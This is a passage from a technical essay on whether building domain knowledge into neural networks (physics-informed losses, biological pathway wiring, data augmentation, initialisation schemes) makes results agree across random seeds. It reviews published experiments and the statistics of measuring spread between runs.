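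The wiring also gives each hidden unit a fixed role. Units connected to different genes can't be swapped, which removes the kind of symmetry that Kolen and Pollack hoped domain knowledge would remove.

Thapa and colleagues recommend prior knowledge mainly because molecular datasets usually have far more measurements than patients, which lets networks learn random fluctuations. They argue that restricting the set of possible models should make the trained network work better on new patients. Better performance would not by itself show that repeated runs rely on the same pathways.

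### Examples generated from rules

Knowledge can also enter through the training data. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Yaser Abu-Mostafa developed a framework for learning from what he called "hints". As Muralidhar and colleagues describe it, a program generates data that follow a known rule, and the network trains on them alongside the ordinary examples. Data augmentation can also encode knowledge, for instance by adding rotated copies of images whose labels do not depend on orientation.

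In the linear model of 10-by-10 images, training on turned copies gives the same variance across runs and the same expected error as sharing weights. Each training image becomes four examples, so n images fix 4n of the 100 directions. The variance is then s² × (100 − 4n)/100, which equals the shared-weight model's s² × (25 − n)/25. But the model trained on turned copies can still give a new image and its turned copy different scores, which shared weights prevent for every image.

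*Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (2022) compared networks with rotational symmetry built into their architecture (equivariant networks) to ordinary networks trained on rotated copies of the data, using handwritten digits projected onto a sphere. With smaller training sets, the equivariant network was more accurate than the ordinary networks, even though it had fewer weights. With enough rotated copies, a sufficiently large ordinary network performed about as well. This comparison, too, is about accuracy, not how much results differ between runs.

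Muralidhar and colleagues prefer penalties to generated examples because it is hard to generate data that represent a rule fully without biasing the model. The choice of examples can matter. *Neural Operator-enabled Topology-informed Evolutionary Strategy for PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) trained one network on physically informed designs for devices that control light, and another on the same number of random pixel patterns. A search program then used each network to produce new designs. The network trained on random patterns led to worse designs on average, and the variance in their efficiency was about ten times as large, so the standard deviation was about three times as large. This variation is between finished designs, not between networks trained from different starting weights.

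## The view that encoded knowledge moves the dependence or adds to it

Wang and colleagues' network for bending plates failed almost completely when its loss used differential equations instead of energy. Sceptics of encoded knowledge hold that such failures are common. A knowledge term can make the loss so hard to minimise that every run fails, or that success depends on the starting weights. Even when predictions from different runs agree, the networks may reach them in different ways.

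### Why a flat solution is easy to find

The convection equation describes something that a current carries along at constant speed, such as dye in a stream:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

Here u is the amount of dye at position x and time t, and β is the speed. If u starts as sin x, the exact solution is sin(x − βt), the same wave moving at speed β. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained physics-informed networks on this equation with at least ten seeds per setting. The networks worked at low speeds, but for β above 10 the error reached almost 100% of the size of the solution.

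The networks were large enough to represent the solution. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) showed this for a related convection-diffusion equation. A network learned the solution when trained on its values, but the same network failed when the loss used the equation instead.

A constant also satisfies the convection equation, because both of its derivatives are zero. It fails only at time zero, where it doesn't match the starting wave. In *Improved Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Model Ensembles*, Haitsiukevich and Ilin (2022) examined failed networks and found the correct solution near time zero and a simpler one later that satisfied the equation well. Two networks with different starting weights ended at different wrong solutions.

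A simplified network that can only output A sin(x − ct) shows how this happens. It has to learn the height A = 1 and the speed c = β, and its average loss is

loss = ½(1 − A)² + ½A²(β − c)²

The first term is the error at time zero, and the second measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation. Suppose β is 50 and the network starts with height A = 1 and speed c = 0, so the loss is 1,250. Shrinking the height to 1/2,501 brings the loss below 0.5 without any change in speed. But the wave is then almost flat, so its speed hardly affects the loss, and raising c from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by only 0.000008. The loss keeps falling all the way to the right answer, but so slowly at first that training may stop. If β is 1, the same change in c makes it possible for the loss to fall from 0.25 to zero.

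Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that giving the physics term less weight made the loss easier to minimise, but the resulting solutions did not satisfy the equation. Starting with a small β and raising it gradually worked better, as did solving short stretches of time in order. These changes cut the error by a factor of up to 10 to 100 with the same architecture.

### Two thousand failures

In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the convection equation from 2,000 random starts, and every run failed. The starting weights would seem not to matter if we looked only at whether runs succeeded or failed.

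Xu and colleagues blame rounding. Programs usually store each weight in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Physics-informed networks often train with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients to choose better steps. It stops when its steps make too little difference, and the usual threshold is 0.0000001. That is about the size of the rounding error in single precision, so L-BFGS can stop while it is still making slow progress. Double precision keeps about 16 digits. The table gives the average error and reported variation for four equations, as percentages of the size of the solution.

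| Equation | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| Convection | 76.4 ± 6.9 | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Reaction | 97.8 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 1.1 |
| Wave | 28.4 ± 5.7 | 0.8 ± 0.3 |
| Allen–Cahn | 96.6 ± 3.0 | 5.5 ± 1.1 |

On the reaction equation, which describes a substance that grows until it reaches a limit, the errors varied less among the failed networks than among the successful ones.

Xu and colleagues also argue that the failed networks lie in the same basin as the right solution. They reason that if the right solution had its own basin, some of the 2,000 starts should have reached it. This is weak evidence, because 2,000 failures only rule out a success rate above about 0.15%. A second experiment is more convincing. They took a network that had stopped in single precision and continued training it in double precision. The loss fell slowly and the error fell steeply, without the rise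 in loss that a barrier between basins would cause.

Changing the optimiser can also make training succeed on the convection equation. Haitsiukevich and Ilin compared optimisers on this equation over ten seeds with β = 30. The average error was 82.7% with L-BFGS alone and 1.3% with Adam. But Adam failed on a fast reaction equation, with an average error of 88.7%.

For such cases, Haitsiukevich and Ilin train five networks together. At first, the loss includes the equation only at points near time zero. They then add points close to those where the five networks' predictions agree, since incorrect predictions often differ between networks. This cut the error on the fast reaction equation to 1.3%, with a spread of 0.4 percentage points. The method did worse when it added points too far from the solved region, because all five networks could then settle on the same trivial solution.

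### Testing the remedy seed by seed

He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, tested whether double precision works for every seed. Their main study has 144 runs, some of them preregistered, and a separate study has 85. They counted a run as successful if its error was below 5%.

They compared double precision with a rival remedy that replaces the ordinary network with a state-space model, which processes short sequences of time points in order. The rival remedy also adds a consistency term to the loss, which penalises differences between the predictions that overlapping sequences give at the same point. The table shows the percentage error for each seed on the convection equation with β = 50.

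| Network | Precision | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single | 100.5 | 89.6 | 80.6 | 91.4 | 80.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Ordinary | Double | 8.0 | 73.8 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 1 of 5 |
| State-space | Single | 202.7 | 136.1 | 118.8 | 132.7 | 137.2 | 0 of 5 |
| State-space | Double | 131.2 | 140.0 | 129.8 | 123.8 | 132.6 | 0 of 5 |
| State-space with consistency term | Single | 1.1 | 4.98 | 54.9 | 38.6 | 90.4 | 2 of 5 |
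| State-space with consistency term | Double | 0.6 | 128.7 | 0.5 | 16.8 | 2.6 | 3 of 5 |

Double precision alone rescued one seed in five. The consistency term rescued two, or three in combination with double precision.

The success counts understate how much double precision helped the ordinary network. On the convection equation, it cut the error to 8% or less for four of the five seeds. On the reaction equation, four seeds had errors of about 98% without it. With it, all five had errors between 4.2% and 6.5%, but only one run met the 5% threshold for success. Xu and colleagues' average error on that equation was 5.0%, so many of their runs would presumably have missed the threshold too. Across 60 of He and Yuan's runs on the two equations, raising the threshold from 3% to 7% increased the success rate from 25% to 48%. The two papers therefore disagree less about the errors than their conclusions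 suggest. The main exception is seed 1 on the convection equation, which had an error of 73.8% even in double precision.

Double precision also made the results vary more between runs. The ordinary network's average error on the convection equation fell from 88% to 20%, while the spread rose from 8.5 points to 30. Every run had failed in single precision, but with double precision the outcome depended on the seed. All runs on an equation used the same grid of points, so the seed probably affected the results mainly through the starting weights.

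With the consistency term, switching to double precision made seed 2 succeed and seed 1 fail. The switch had a similar effect when He and Yuan trained ordinary networks on the wave equation with ten seeds. Four runs succeeded in single precision and six in double, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.73). Only one seed succeeded in both and one in neither, so the switch changed the outcome for the other eight.

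He and Yuan conclude that the effect of a remedy depends on the seed. But switching precision also changes every rounding error, and in Summers and Dinneen's networks a one-bit change altered many predictions. Any tiny disturbance might therefore change which seeds succeed. If so, seed 2 is not especially suited to double precision. Repeating each run at the same precision with one weight slightly altered would test this.

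The consistency term supports the case for encoded knowledge, because it adds the knowledge that the solution at a given moment must be the same wherever the calculation began. In single precision, all five runs with the term had lower errors than all five state-space runs without it (p = 0.008). On the reaction equation, all ten runs with the term succeeded. In the separate study, no run succeeded when the term's weight was 300 or less, two of five did at 1,000, and three of five did at 3,000. The remedy was still less dependable than earlier results suggested. Xu and colleagues list an average error of 2.0% for the same method on the convection equation in single precision, but three of He and Yuan's five runs there had errors above 38%.

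The separate study also tested the optimiser's stopping threshold. In the simplified network, raising c from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.00000008, which is below the usual threshold in either precision. When He and Yuan made the threshold 100 times stricter, the ordinary network's median error fell from 101% to 72% in single precision and to 31% in double. Training took 16 to 21 times as long, and still only one seed in five succeeded. These runs called the optimiser differently from those in the main study, but they suggest that higher precision helps more when the stopping threshold is stricter.

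### Variation on easier equations

Runs can differ considerably even when the equation is easy enough for most of them to succeed. Humagain and Schneidereit (2025), in *Strategies for training point distributions in physics-informed neural networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer on the equation of a simple oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. They used 200 seeds for each of five ways of placing the training points. The standard deviation of the error was larger than the average error for all five. Errors cannot be negative, so a minority of runs did much worse than the rest.

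They list results for ten of the seeds. With one fixed layout of points, so that only the starting weights changed, the errors ranged from 0.001 to 0.022 on a wave of height 1. All ten solutions would be good enough for many purposes, but the largest error was 22 times the smallest. On the Poisson equation, which describes electric fields among other things, the largest error with the same type of layout was three times the smallest.

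Users of physics-informed networks can partly deal with this variation, because they can use the loss to check a solution without any solved examples. They can train several networks and keep the one with the lowest loss. For the oscillator, this would have picked the most accurate of the ten listed runs. The loss is an imperfect guide, because the Poisson run with the highest loss had the lowest error. Choosing among runs also cannot help when every run fails.

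Checking the equation at more points (a higher resolution) does not guarantee success either. *Binary Black Hole Puncture Initial Data with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks that calculate the starting state for simulations of black holes. For a one-dimensional version, it reports 416 runs, with 16 seeds for each combination of 13 resolutions and two kinds of boundary condition. Higher resolution improved the typical accuracy, but training still failed with some seeds.

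Formulating the physics better can make runs agree closely. *Weak and entropy physics-informed neural networks for conservation laws* (2026) enforces conservation over small regions, which suits problems with shock waves, where the solution jumps and has no derivative. The method was tested on a tube in which high-pressure gas bursts into low-pressure gas. Over ten runs with different starting weights and sampled regions, the standard deviation of the error was about 0.00001 for density, pressure and energy, and about 0.0001 for velocity. The paper reports that these deviations were small compared with the average errors. Most of the error was therefore common to all ten runs, and trying more starting weights would hardly have reduced it.

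### Learning the start from easier equations

In *LIGO-PINN* (2026), Anurag, Adhikari and colleagues reply to the sceptical view by adding more knowledge, this time in the starting weights. Their program learns the weights from easier versions of the same equation. For convection, these have β between 5 and 25. In each of 200 rounds, the program copies the current starting weights, trains each copy for ten steps on a different easy version, and then updates the starting weights:

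new start = old start − rate × gradient of the copies' total loss after training

The program therefore searches for starting weights from which a little training produces a large improvement. It updates only the first layer at first and gradually adds deeper layers. Ordinary training on the hard equation then begins from the learned weights.

The table shows the average error and spread over five seeds for a wave of height 1. The paper gives two sets of results for random starting weights drawn with Glorot and Bengio's rule.

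| β | Random start, first set | Random start, second set | Learned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.010 ± 0.005 | 0.013 ± 0.007 | 0.007 ± 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.015 ± 0.005 | 0.012 ± 0.004 | 0.012 ± 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.088 ± 0.153 | 0.016 ± 0.002 | 0.014 ± 0.002 |
| 70 | 0.160 ± 0.199 | 0.026 ± 0.007 | 0.018 ± 0.005 |
| 80 | 0.170 ± 0.207 | – | 0.087 ± 0.147 |

The learned start had the lowest average error at every speed, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In the first set, the large spreads at β = 60 and 70 suggest that one or two of the five random starts failed. The second set shows no sign of failures at those speeds, and the learned start was only slightly better there. At β = 80, the learned start's results are consistent with four good runs and one failed run with an error above 0.3.

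The learned start did better on a harder problem, the flow of a fluid past a cylinder. At the highest flow setting, the average error in pressure was 0.006 with a spread of 0.0001, compared with 0.035 and 0.066 for random starts. The method needs a family of easier equations to learn from, and it added about 21% to the total computing time.

As with BERT, much of the problem came from the training recipe. At β = 40, random starts had an average error of 0.74 with the original recipe. Drawing new points at every step and adjusting the learning rate during training reduced that error to 0.010, with the starting weights chosen the same way.

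### Same accuracy, different explanations

Researchers use networks wired like biological pathways partly to find out which genes and pathways matter in a disease, but two such networks can be equally accurate and point to different genes and pathways.

The linear model with two weights shows why. Suppose two genes always mutate together, so their inputs are always equal. Runs with weights (1.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.4) then make identical predictions but rely mainly on different genes. Wiring each gene to its known pathways doesn't prevent this if the two genes belong to different pathways.

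Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, looked for this effect in P-NET, a published network that predicts whether prostate cancer has spread. Its hidden units stand for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, and its data come from 1,013 patients. After training, a standard method gives each unit an importance score for its contribution to the predictions.

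Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET with 50 new seeds. All the networks predicted about as well as the published one, and many importance scores were similar, but a significant number differed. In two of the six layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute the differences to the starting weights, although the seeds may also have controlled other random parts of training.

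A second model, DTox, which predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. The correlation between two runs' importance scores ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, and at −0.98 the units that mattered most in one run mattered least in the other.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging the scores over many runs. Averaging 50 independent runs reduces the standard deviation of a score's random variation by a factor of about seven. But if the runs fall into groups with nearly opposite scores, as some of the DTox runs seem to, the average may not describe any of the groups.

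The study has no comparison with ordinary networks, so these results don't show that pathway wiring makes explanations less stable. Defenders of the wiring can also point out that it makes the instability visible, because units with fixed roles let researchers compare scores directly between runs.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 similar models and found only one that its developers had trained repeatedly. A later review, *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, repeats their warning and links the instability to small numbers of patients. It lists dropout and limits on the weights as common remedies. The review relies on their study for this point, so it is not an independent replication. It also describes a comparison in which two networks wired from different biological databases outperformed ordinary ones, but that result concerns accuracy rather than stability.

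### When the wiring determines the explanation

Importance scores can also agree between runs for the wrong reason. Some genes and pathways have many more known connections than others, so more information reaches their units, and they may score highly whatever the data contain.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny tested this with two controls. In the first, they altered the data so that every gene predicted the outcome perfectly. All genes were then equally informative, so any difference in importance had to come from the wiring. In the second, they shuffled the outcomes among the patients. This left nothing real to learn, and accuracy on new patients fell to about the level of guessing.

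In both controls, some units still scored much higher than others, and the scores were similar across about 50 runs. The networks trained on shuffled outcomes therefore tended to give high scores to the same genes, even though shuffling had removed any real link between genes and outcomes. Their scores correlated at 0.48 with those from the real data, so the wiring probably influenced the published explanation too.

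To correct for this, Esser-Skala and Fortelny average the scores over the real runs and subtract the average over the shuffled ones. The androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, kept a high score. TP53, a gene involved in many processes, fell below zero, so its high original score came mainly from its position in the network.

They then trained P-NET on four types of cancer. The correlations between the importance scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 afterwards. Averaging alone could not have produced this drop, because the wiring has the same effect in every run.

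### Wrong or incomplete knowledge

Small mistakes in the knowledge can cause large errors that every run shares. Suppose someone trains a network on the convection equation with a speed of 49 when the true speed is 50. A network that solves the equation perfectly then learns sin(x − 49t) instead of sin(x − 50t). The two waves start together but are a full radian apart at t = 1. Averaged over that time, the error is

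√(2(1 − sin 1)) = 56%

of the size of the solution. A 2% mistake in the speed has made more than half of the solution wrong, and a perfect fit from every start would hide it.

If the constants in the equations are uncertain, the network can learn them from measurements, but only if the equations have the right form. Anurag and colleagues did this for the flow past a cylinder by treating two constants as extra weights. Training from the learned start gave an average error of 0.015 in the first constant, compared with 0.087 for the original recipe with random starts.

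Knowledge can also be correct but incomplete. A physics-informed network usually checks its equation only at chosen points, and He and Yuan cite a proof that infinitely many wrong functions satisfy an equation at any finite set of points. Take the equation u′ = 0 with u = 0 at time zero, whose only solution is u = 0. If the program checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the function

u = t − sin(200πt)/(200π)

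passes every check, because its slope is 1 − cos(200πt), which is zero at each of those points. Yet it rises from 0 to 1. Checking at new points throughout training would expose this error, and the consistency term aims to exclude such functions in another way.

In a network wired from known pathways, a missing connection can prevent the network from learning a real interaction, however many patients are in the data. KBANN adds the missing connections with weights near zero, so training can strengthen them if the data support them. This makes the network less dependent on complete knowledge, but it also restores some of the freedom that the wiring removed. With few patients, how the network uses that freedom may again depend on the starting weights.

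## How to tell whether the knowledge itself reduced the spread

A network wired from known pathways may give steadier results than an ordinary one for reasons other than the knowledge in its wiring. The wiring also removes most of the weights, and the network's designers may have spent longer tuning it. Monaco, in *Theory-guided Data Science models*, warns that added constraints can make learning harder, and calls the evaluation of such methods an open question. To tell whether the knowledge itself reduced the spread, researchers need enough runs to measure the spread and comparisons in which only the knowledge changes.

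### How many runs it takes

Suppose the results of n runs follow a bell curve with true standard deviation σ, and s is the standard deviation calculated from them. Then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared draws from a standard bell curve. For five runs, it lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of samples. Solving for σ gives the interval

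s × √(4/11.14) to s × √(4/0.484), or 0.60s to 2.87s

If five runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true value could therefore be 0.6 or 2.9.

Comparing two groups is harder, because both estimates are uncertain. The usual F-test divides one group's variance by the other's and checks whether chance could easily produce a ratio that large. With 20 runs per group, the ratio must exceed 2.53 to pass. If knowledge halves the standard deviation, the true ratio is 4, and the observed ratio exceeds 2.53 in 84% of experiments.

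| Runs per group | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Chance of detecting a halved standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.29s | 10% |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.87s | 21% |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.83s | 50% |
| 20 | 0.76s to 1.46s | 84% |
| 50 | 0.84s to 1.25s | over 99% |

Detecting a reduction of only a quarter takes nearly 100 runs per group.

Papers usually report three to five seeds. Wang and colleagues used five seeds in their work on bending plates, so they would have failed to detect a halving of the spread about four times out of five. In *PUMP*, Tang and colleagues trained their neural networks with a single random state because another kind of model, the random forest, had hardly varied between random states.

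*Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting weights by training a small language model from five sets of them while keeping the data seed fixed. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, averaged 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046. The paper recommends this as a noise range for future comparisons, but with only five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.13. An improvement of 0.1 could therefore be well outside the noise or within it.

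Small samples also make averages less certain. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* gives a 95% interval 2.9 degrees wide for the average change in the symmetric networks' error at unfamiliar orientations. The calculation multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which suits large samples, but for five runs the multiplier should be 2.78, which widens the interval to 4.1 degrees.

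All these calculations assume a bell curve, and one unusual run can distort them. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes a model whose predictions stay the same if one group of its outputs switches sign, so every solution has a mirror image. Four of the first five seeds gave errors of about 1.52 to 1.56, and the other gave a lower error of 1.29. The standard deviation was 0.10, but it would have been about 0.02 without that run. Adding a constant of 1 to those outputs at the start made every run begin on the positive side. The average error over 14 seeds was then 1.29, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

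The average error fell by more than chance can explain, but the change in spread could easily be due to chance. The symmetry may not explain the lower error, because mirror-image solutions are equally good and starting every run on the same side cannot lower the error by itself. The constant may have helped by moving the starting points away from zero, which is halfway between the two sides. Adding the constant in half the runs and subtracting it in the others would test this.

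### Scrambling the knowledge

A scrambled control replaces the domain knowledge with arbitrary information in the same form. For Anderson and colleagues' breast cancer networks, the control would calculate the distances between patients from three randomly chosen genes instead of the three in the published signature. If the random genes reduced the spread just as much, the biology would not explain the reduction.

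In the linear model, a control with scrambled constraints would reduce the spread exactly as much as real knowledge, because the spread depends only on the number of constraints. Whether the constraints are true affects only the error.

In networks with separate basins of attraction, the content of the knowledge can change the failure rate even when it doesn't affect the spread among successful runs. In the two-unit network, for example, opposite starting signs prevent every failure, whereas matching signs would make every run fail.

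In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) compared 15 published models that use biological pathways with scrambled versions, which had random genes in each pathway but the same number of connections. They ran each version 20 times and found no significant difference in performance for 12 of the models. For the other three, the scrambled version did significantly better, though sometimes by very little. For example, scrambling raised one model's R², the share of variation it explains, from 0.801 to 0.806.

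The table lists five of the models, including P-NET, the prostate cancer network that Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients.

| Model | Prediction | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | State of prostate cancer | 0.899 ± 0.021 | 0.892 ± 0.027 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | 0.600 ± 0.067 | 0.608 ± 0.065 |
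| PathCNN | Long or short survival | 0.745 ± 0.011 | 0.746 ± 0.007 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | 0.693 ± 0.067 | 0.687 ± 0.060 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | 0.974 ± 0.062 | 0.974 ± 0.064 |

One set of random pathways might have been unusually good, so Caranzano and colleagues generated 30 sets for five of the models. The average results were similar. Random pathways also led to similar biological findings in a model of cancer recurrence. The model's 100 highest-ranked features included 21 with known links to tumours when it used real pathways, and 20 when it used random ones.

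Caranzano and colleagues suggest that the benefits credited to pathways come from sparsity, meaning the removal of most connections. The two versions in their main comparison were equally sparse, so it shows only that the biological content added nothing measurable. They also varied the sparsity of five models between 60% and 99%. The pathways' sparsity level never performed significantly better than the best alternative, and it performed significantly worse in two models.

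The standard deviations in the table also look similar. With 20 runs per version, two of them would have to differ by a factor of about 1.6 to be significantly different, and none clearly do. But each run also used a new random split of the patients, which could hide a change in how much the results depend on the starting weights. PASNet had about 93 test patients per run. Even a fixed model with an AUC of 0.6 would vary by about 0.06 on random groups of that size, which is most of the observed spread. Repeating the 20 runs of each version on one fixed split would show whether the knowledge reduces the dependence on starting weights.

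A better control would also preserve the number of pathways each gene belongs to. The scrambling preserves only the number of genes in each pathway, so well-connected genes lose their extra connections. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that those connections affect importance scores.

### Keeping everything else equal

The versions with and without domain knowledge need equal tuning. Correcting BERT's optimiser removed many failed runs without adding any knowledge, and a researcher who tunes only the knowledge-based version may credit the knowledge with that kind of improvement. Caranzano and colleagues reused the settings of the pathway models for the random ones, which if anything favoured the real pathways. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each version and choose between them by average performance, because a very low learning rate can make runs agree by preventing them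 from learning.

Both versions should also share their data splits and data order, which requires a separate seed for each source of randomness. A scrambled network has as many weights as the original, so both can start from the same values.

Researchers should count failed runs separately and define failure before the experiment. About 60 runs per group give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 25% to 5%.

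### Averaging several runs

Knowledge also has to compete with methods that need none. The simplest is to train m networks and average their outputs. Suppose each output has variance σ² over seeds. If the runs are independent, the variance of their sum is mσ², and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m²:

variance of the average = mσ²/m² = σ²/m

The standard deviation therefore falls by a factor of √m. Churn depends on which answer scores highest, so it may not follow this rule exactly, but it comes close. For Summers and Dinneen's 14-layer network, the rule predicts that churn will fall from 10.7% to 7.6% with two networks and to 2.4% with 20. They measured 6.9% and 2.0%.

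The rule fails when the runs share a source of variation. If any two runs have correlation ρ, the m(m − 1) covariances between them add to the variance:

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five runs cuts the standard deviation by only 23%, and no number of runs can cut it by more than 29%.

When a dataset is small, retraining on a different sample can change many individual predictions while changing accuracy much less. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks on nine chemistry datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples. For each retraining, they drew a new sample with replacement from the training set. Two retrained networks typically differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points in accuracy but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples.

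If the starting weights had caused most of this churn, averaging five networks trained on the same sample would have cut it by about 55%. Such ensembles, and two other methods that leave the sample unchanged, changed churn by between −22% and +13%. Bagging, which trains each of the five networks on its own sample, cut churn by 40% to 54%. On these datasets, the choice of examples evidently mattered much more than the starting weights. However, each sample contained only about 63% of the distinct training examples, so this test changes the data more than adding a few new molecules would.

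Prastalo and Jablonka also trained pairs of networks on different samples, with a penalty when their predictions differed. This typically left churn 45% lower than bagging two networks did. The penalty contains no chemistry, so a chemical constraint should have to reduce churn by more than the penalty does before anyone credits the chemical knowledge.

Averaging m networks takes m times as much computation for training, and usually for prediction too. It does not remove errors that all the runs share, and it handles failed runs badly. If 10% of runs fail, 41% of five-network averages include at least one failed run. It also applies only to outputs, because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one.

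### General pre-training and better starting schemes

Pre-training on a large general dataset replaces most of the random starting weights with values that every run shares. Picard's pretrained networks varied less than those he trained from scratch, but he also tested them on more examples, which could explain the difference. Each pretrained run took between two and nearly four hours on a graphics processor, not counting the pre-training. McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of BERT differed widely on unfamiliar sentences, even though they shared most of their starting weights.

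A better initialisation scheme needs far fewer resources. *Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2025) proposes one that uses no knowledge of the task. In a layer with n inputs and m outputs, where m is at most n, each unit's weights form a row of length 1, at right angles to every other row. The scheme picks at random from the sets of such rows whose entries have the largest possible sum, √(mn). Signals with a positive average then keep a positive average, so fewer ReLU units output zero.

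The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits after training on a few examples per digit. The networks have ten hidden layers, and each setting has 50 runs.

| Examples per digit | He's rule | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 | 43.3 ± 2.9 |
| 2 | 34.4 ± 5.0 | 52.2 ± 4.0 |
| 4 | 43.7 ± 4.9 | 64.0 ± 2.3 |
| 8 | 53.9 ± 4.8 | 71.9 ± 2.2 |

Accuracy rose by 16 to 20 points, and with four or eight examples per digit the spread more than halved. But with 50 hidden layers and one example per digit, the spread rose from 2.6 to 4.7, because networks with He's rule averaged only 13.8% and their accuracies could vary only a little. In a preliminary experiment, Lee and colleagues drew new training images for every trial. If they did the same here, the spread also includes variation from the choice of images.

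They also trained networks with 100 hidden layers on the full set of digits, using 20 seeds. An existing scheme with rows at right angles but no control over their sum averaged 63.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 39.0. Those figures are consistent with 13 runs near 91% and seven that gave every image the same label. The new scheme averaged 96.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3. On pictures of clothing, the existing scheme scored 10.00 ± 0.00, with no spread because all 20 runs failed.

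Another control kept the positive average but dropped the right angles. It reached 95.2% on the digits, so the positive average accounts for most of the improvement. Tests of encoded knowledge need the same kind of control and a baseline with a starting scheme this good. The scheme adds only a short matrix calculation per layer before training.

### Removing interchangeable units

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) removed symmetries, as Kolen and Pollack had suggested, but without using domain knowledge. They froze a few randomly chosen weights in each unit at random values, which they kept the same in every run, so units could no longer be swapped without changing what the network computes.

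Blending separately trained networks then worked much better. For a wide image classifier, the loss barrier halfway between two networks fell from 2.64 to 0.03. But the networks' weights could end up farther apart. Among thousands of small image classifiers, the average distance per weight rose from 0.0034 to 0.0051.

The effect on the spread in accuracy was mixed. Lim and colleagues measured it over ten runs of Bayesian networks, which learn a range of values for each weight. The spread fell from 1.2 to 0.6 points in a 20-layer classifier, rose from 0.31 to 0.50 in an eight-layer network and stayed at 0.62 in another classifier. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 55.2% in a 16-layer network that had barely trained before. But the frozen weights are usually much larger than ordinary starting weights, so their size may have caused this improvement.

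There is little reason to expect removing symmetry to reduce churn. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes it as collapsing equivalent regions of weight space into one. Networks in equivalent regions already give identical predictions, so the symmetry between them never caused any churn. *The Empirical Impact of Reducing Symmetries on the Performance of Deep Ensembles* (Chernov and Novitskij, 2025) supports this. In its tests of ensembles of up to 64 networks on five datasets, ensembles gained more from extra members when the networks had fewer symmetries. Extra members help only if their predictions differ, so these networks must still have disagreed.

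Freezing weights can also slow training and reduce accuracy. In the most extreme setting, a classifier took 72 passes through the data to reach a training accuracy that an ordinary classifier reached in 11. Across the thousands of small classifiers, average test accuracy was 64.0% with frozen weights and 73.8% without.

### An experiment that could decide

Simulated patients would make a good first test, because the researcher knows which pathways are correct and can generate as many test cases as needed. Suppose each patient has 1,000 gene measurements, and the outcome depends on the activity of 50 pathways with 40 genes each. An ordinary first layer with 50 units has 50,000 weights, while a layer that connects each unit only to the genes in one pathway has 2,000.

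The training sets would contain 100, 300, 1,000 and 10,000 patients, each including all the patients in the smaller sets. All networks would share a test set of 100,000 patients, on which independent errors could cause a spread of at most 0.16 points. Only the starting weights would change between runs of the same network.

| Networks | Runs per training set |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with He's rule | 300 |
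| Ordinary, with Lee and colleagues' scheme | 60 |
| Wired from the correct pathways | 60 |
| Wired from scrambled pathways | 10 wirings × 60 |
| Wired from pathways with half the connections scrambled | 10 wirings × 60 |

The 300 ordinary runs also provide 60 separate averages of five networks. For the scrambled networks, the spread must be measured across the 60 runs within each wiring, because differences between wirings would inflate it. The half-scrambled networks show what happens when the knowledge is partly wrong. *The Symmetry Budget* (2026) uses a similar graded test, breaking an assumed symmetry by four different amounts and training networks from 40 seeds at each.

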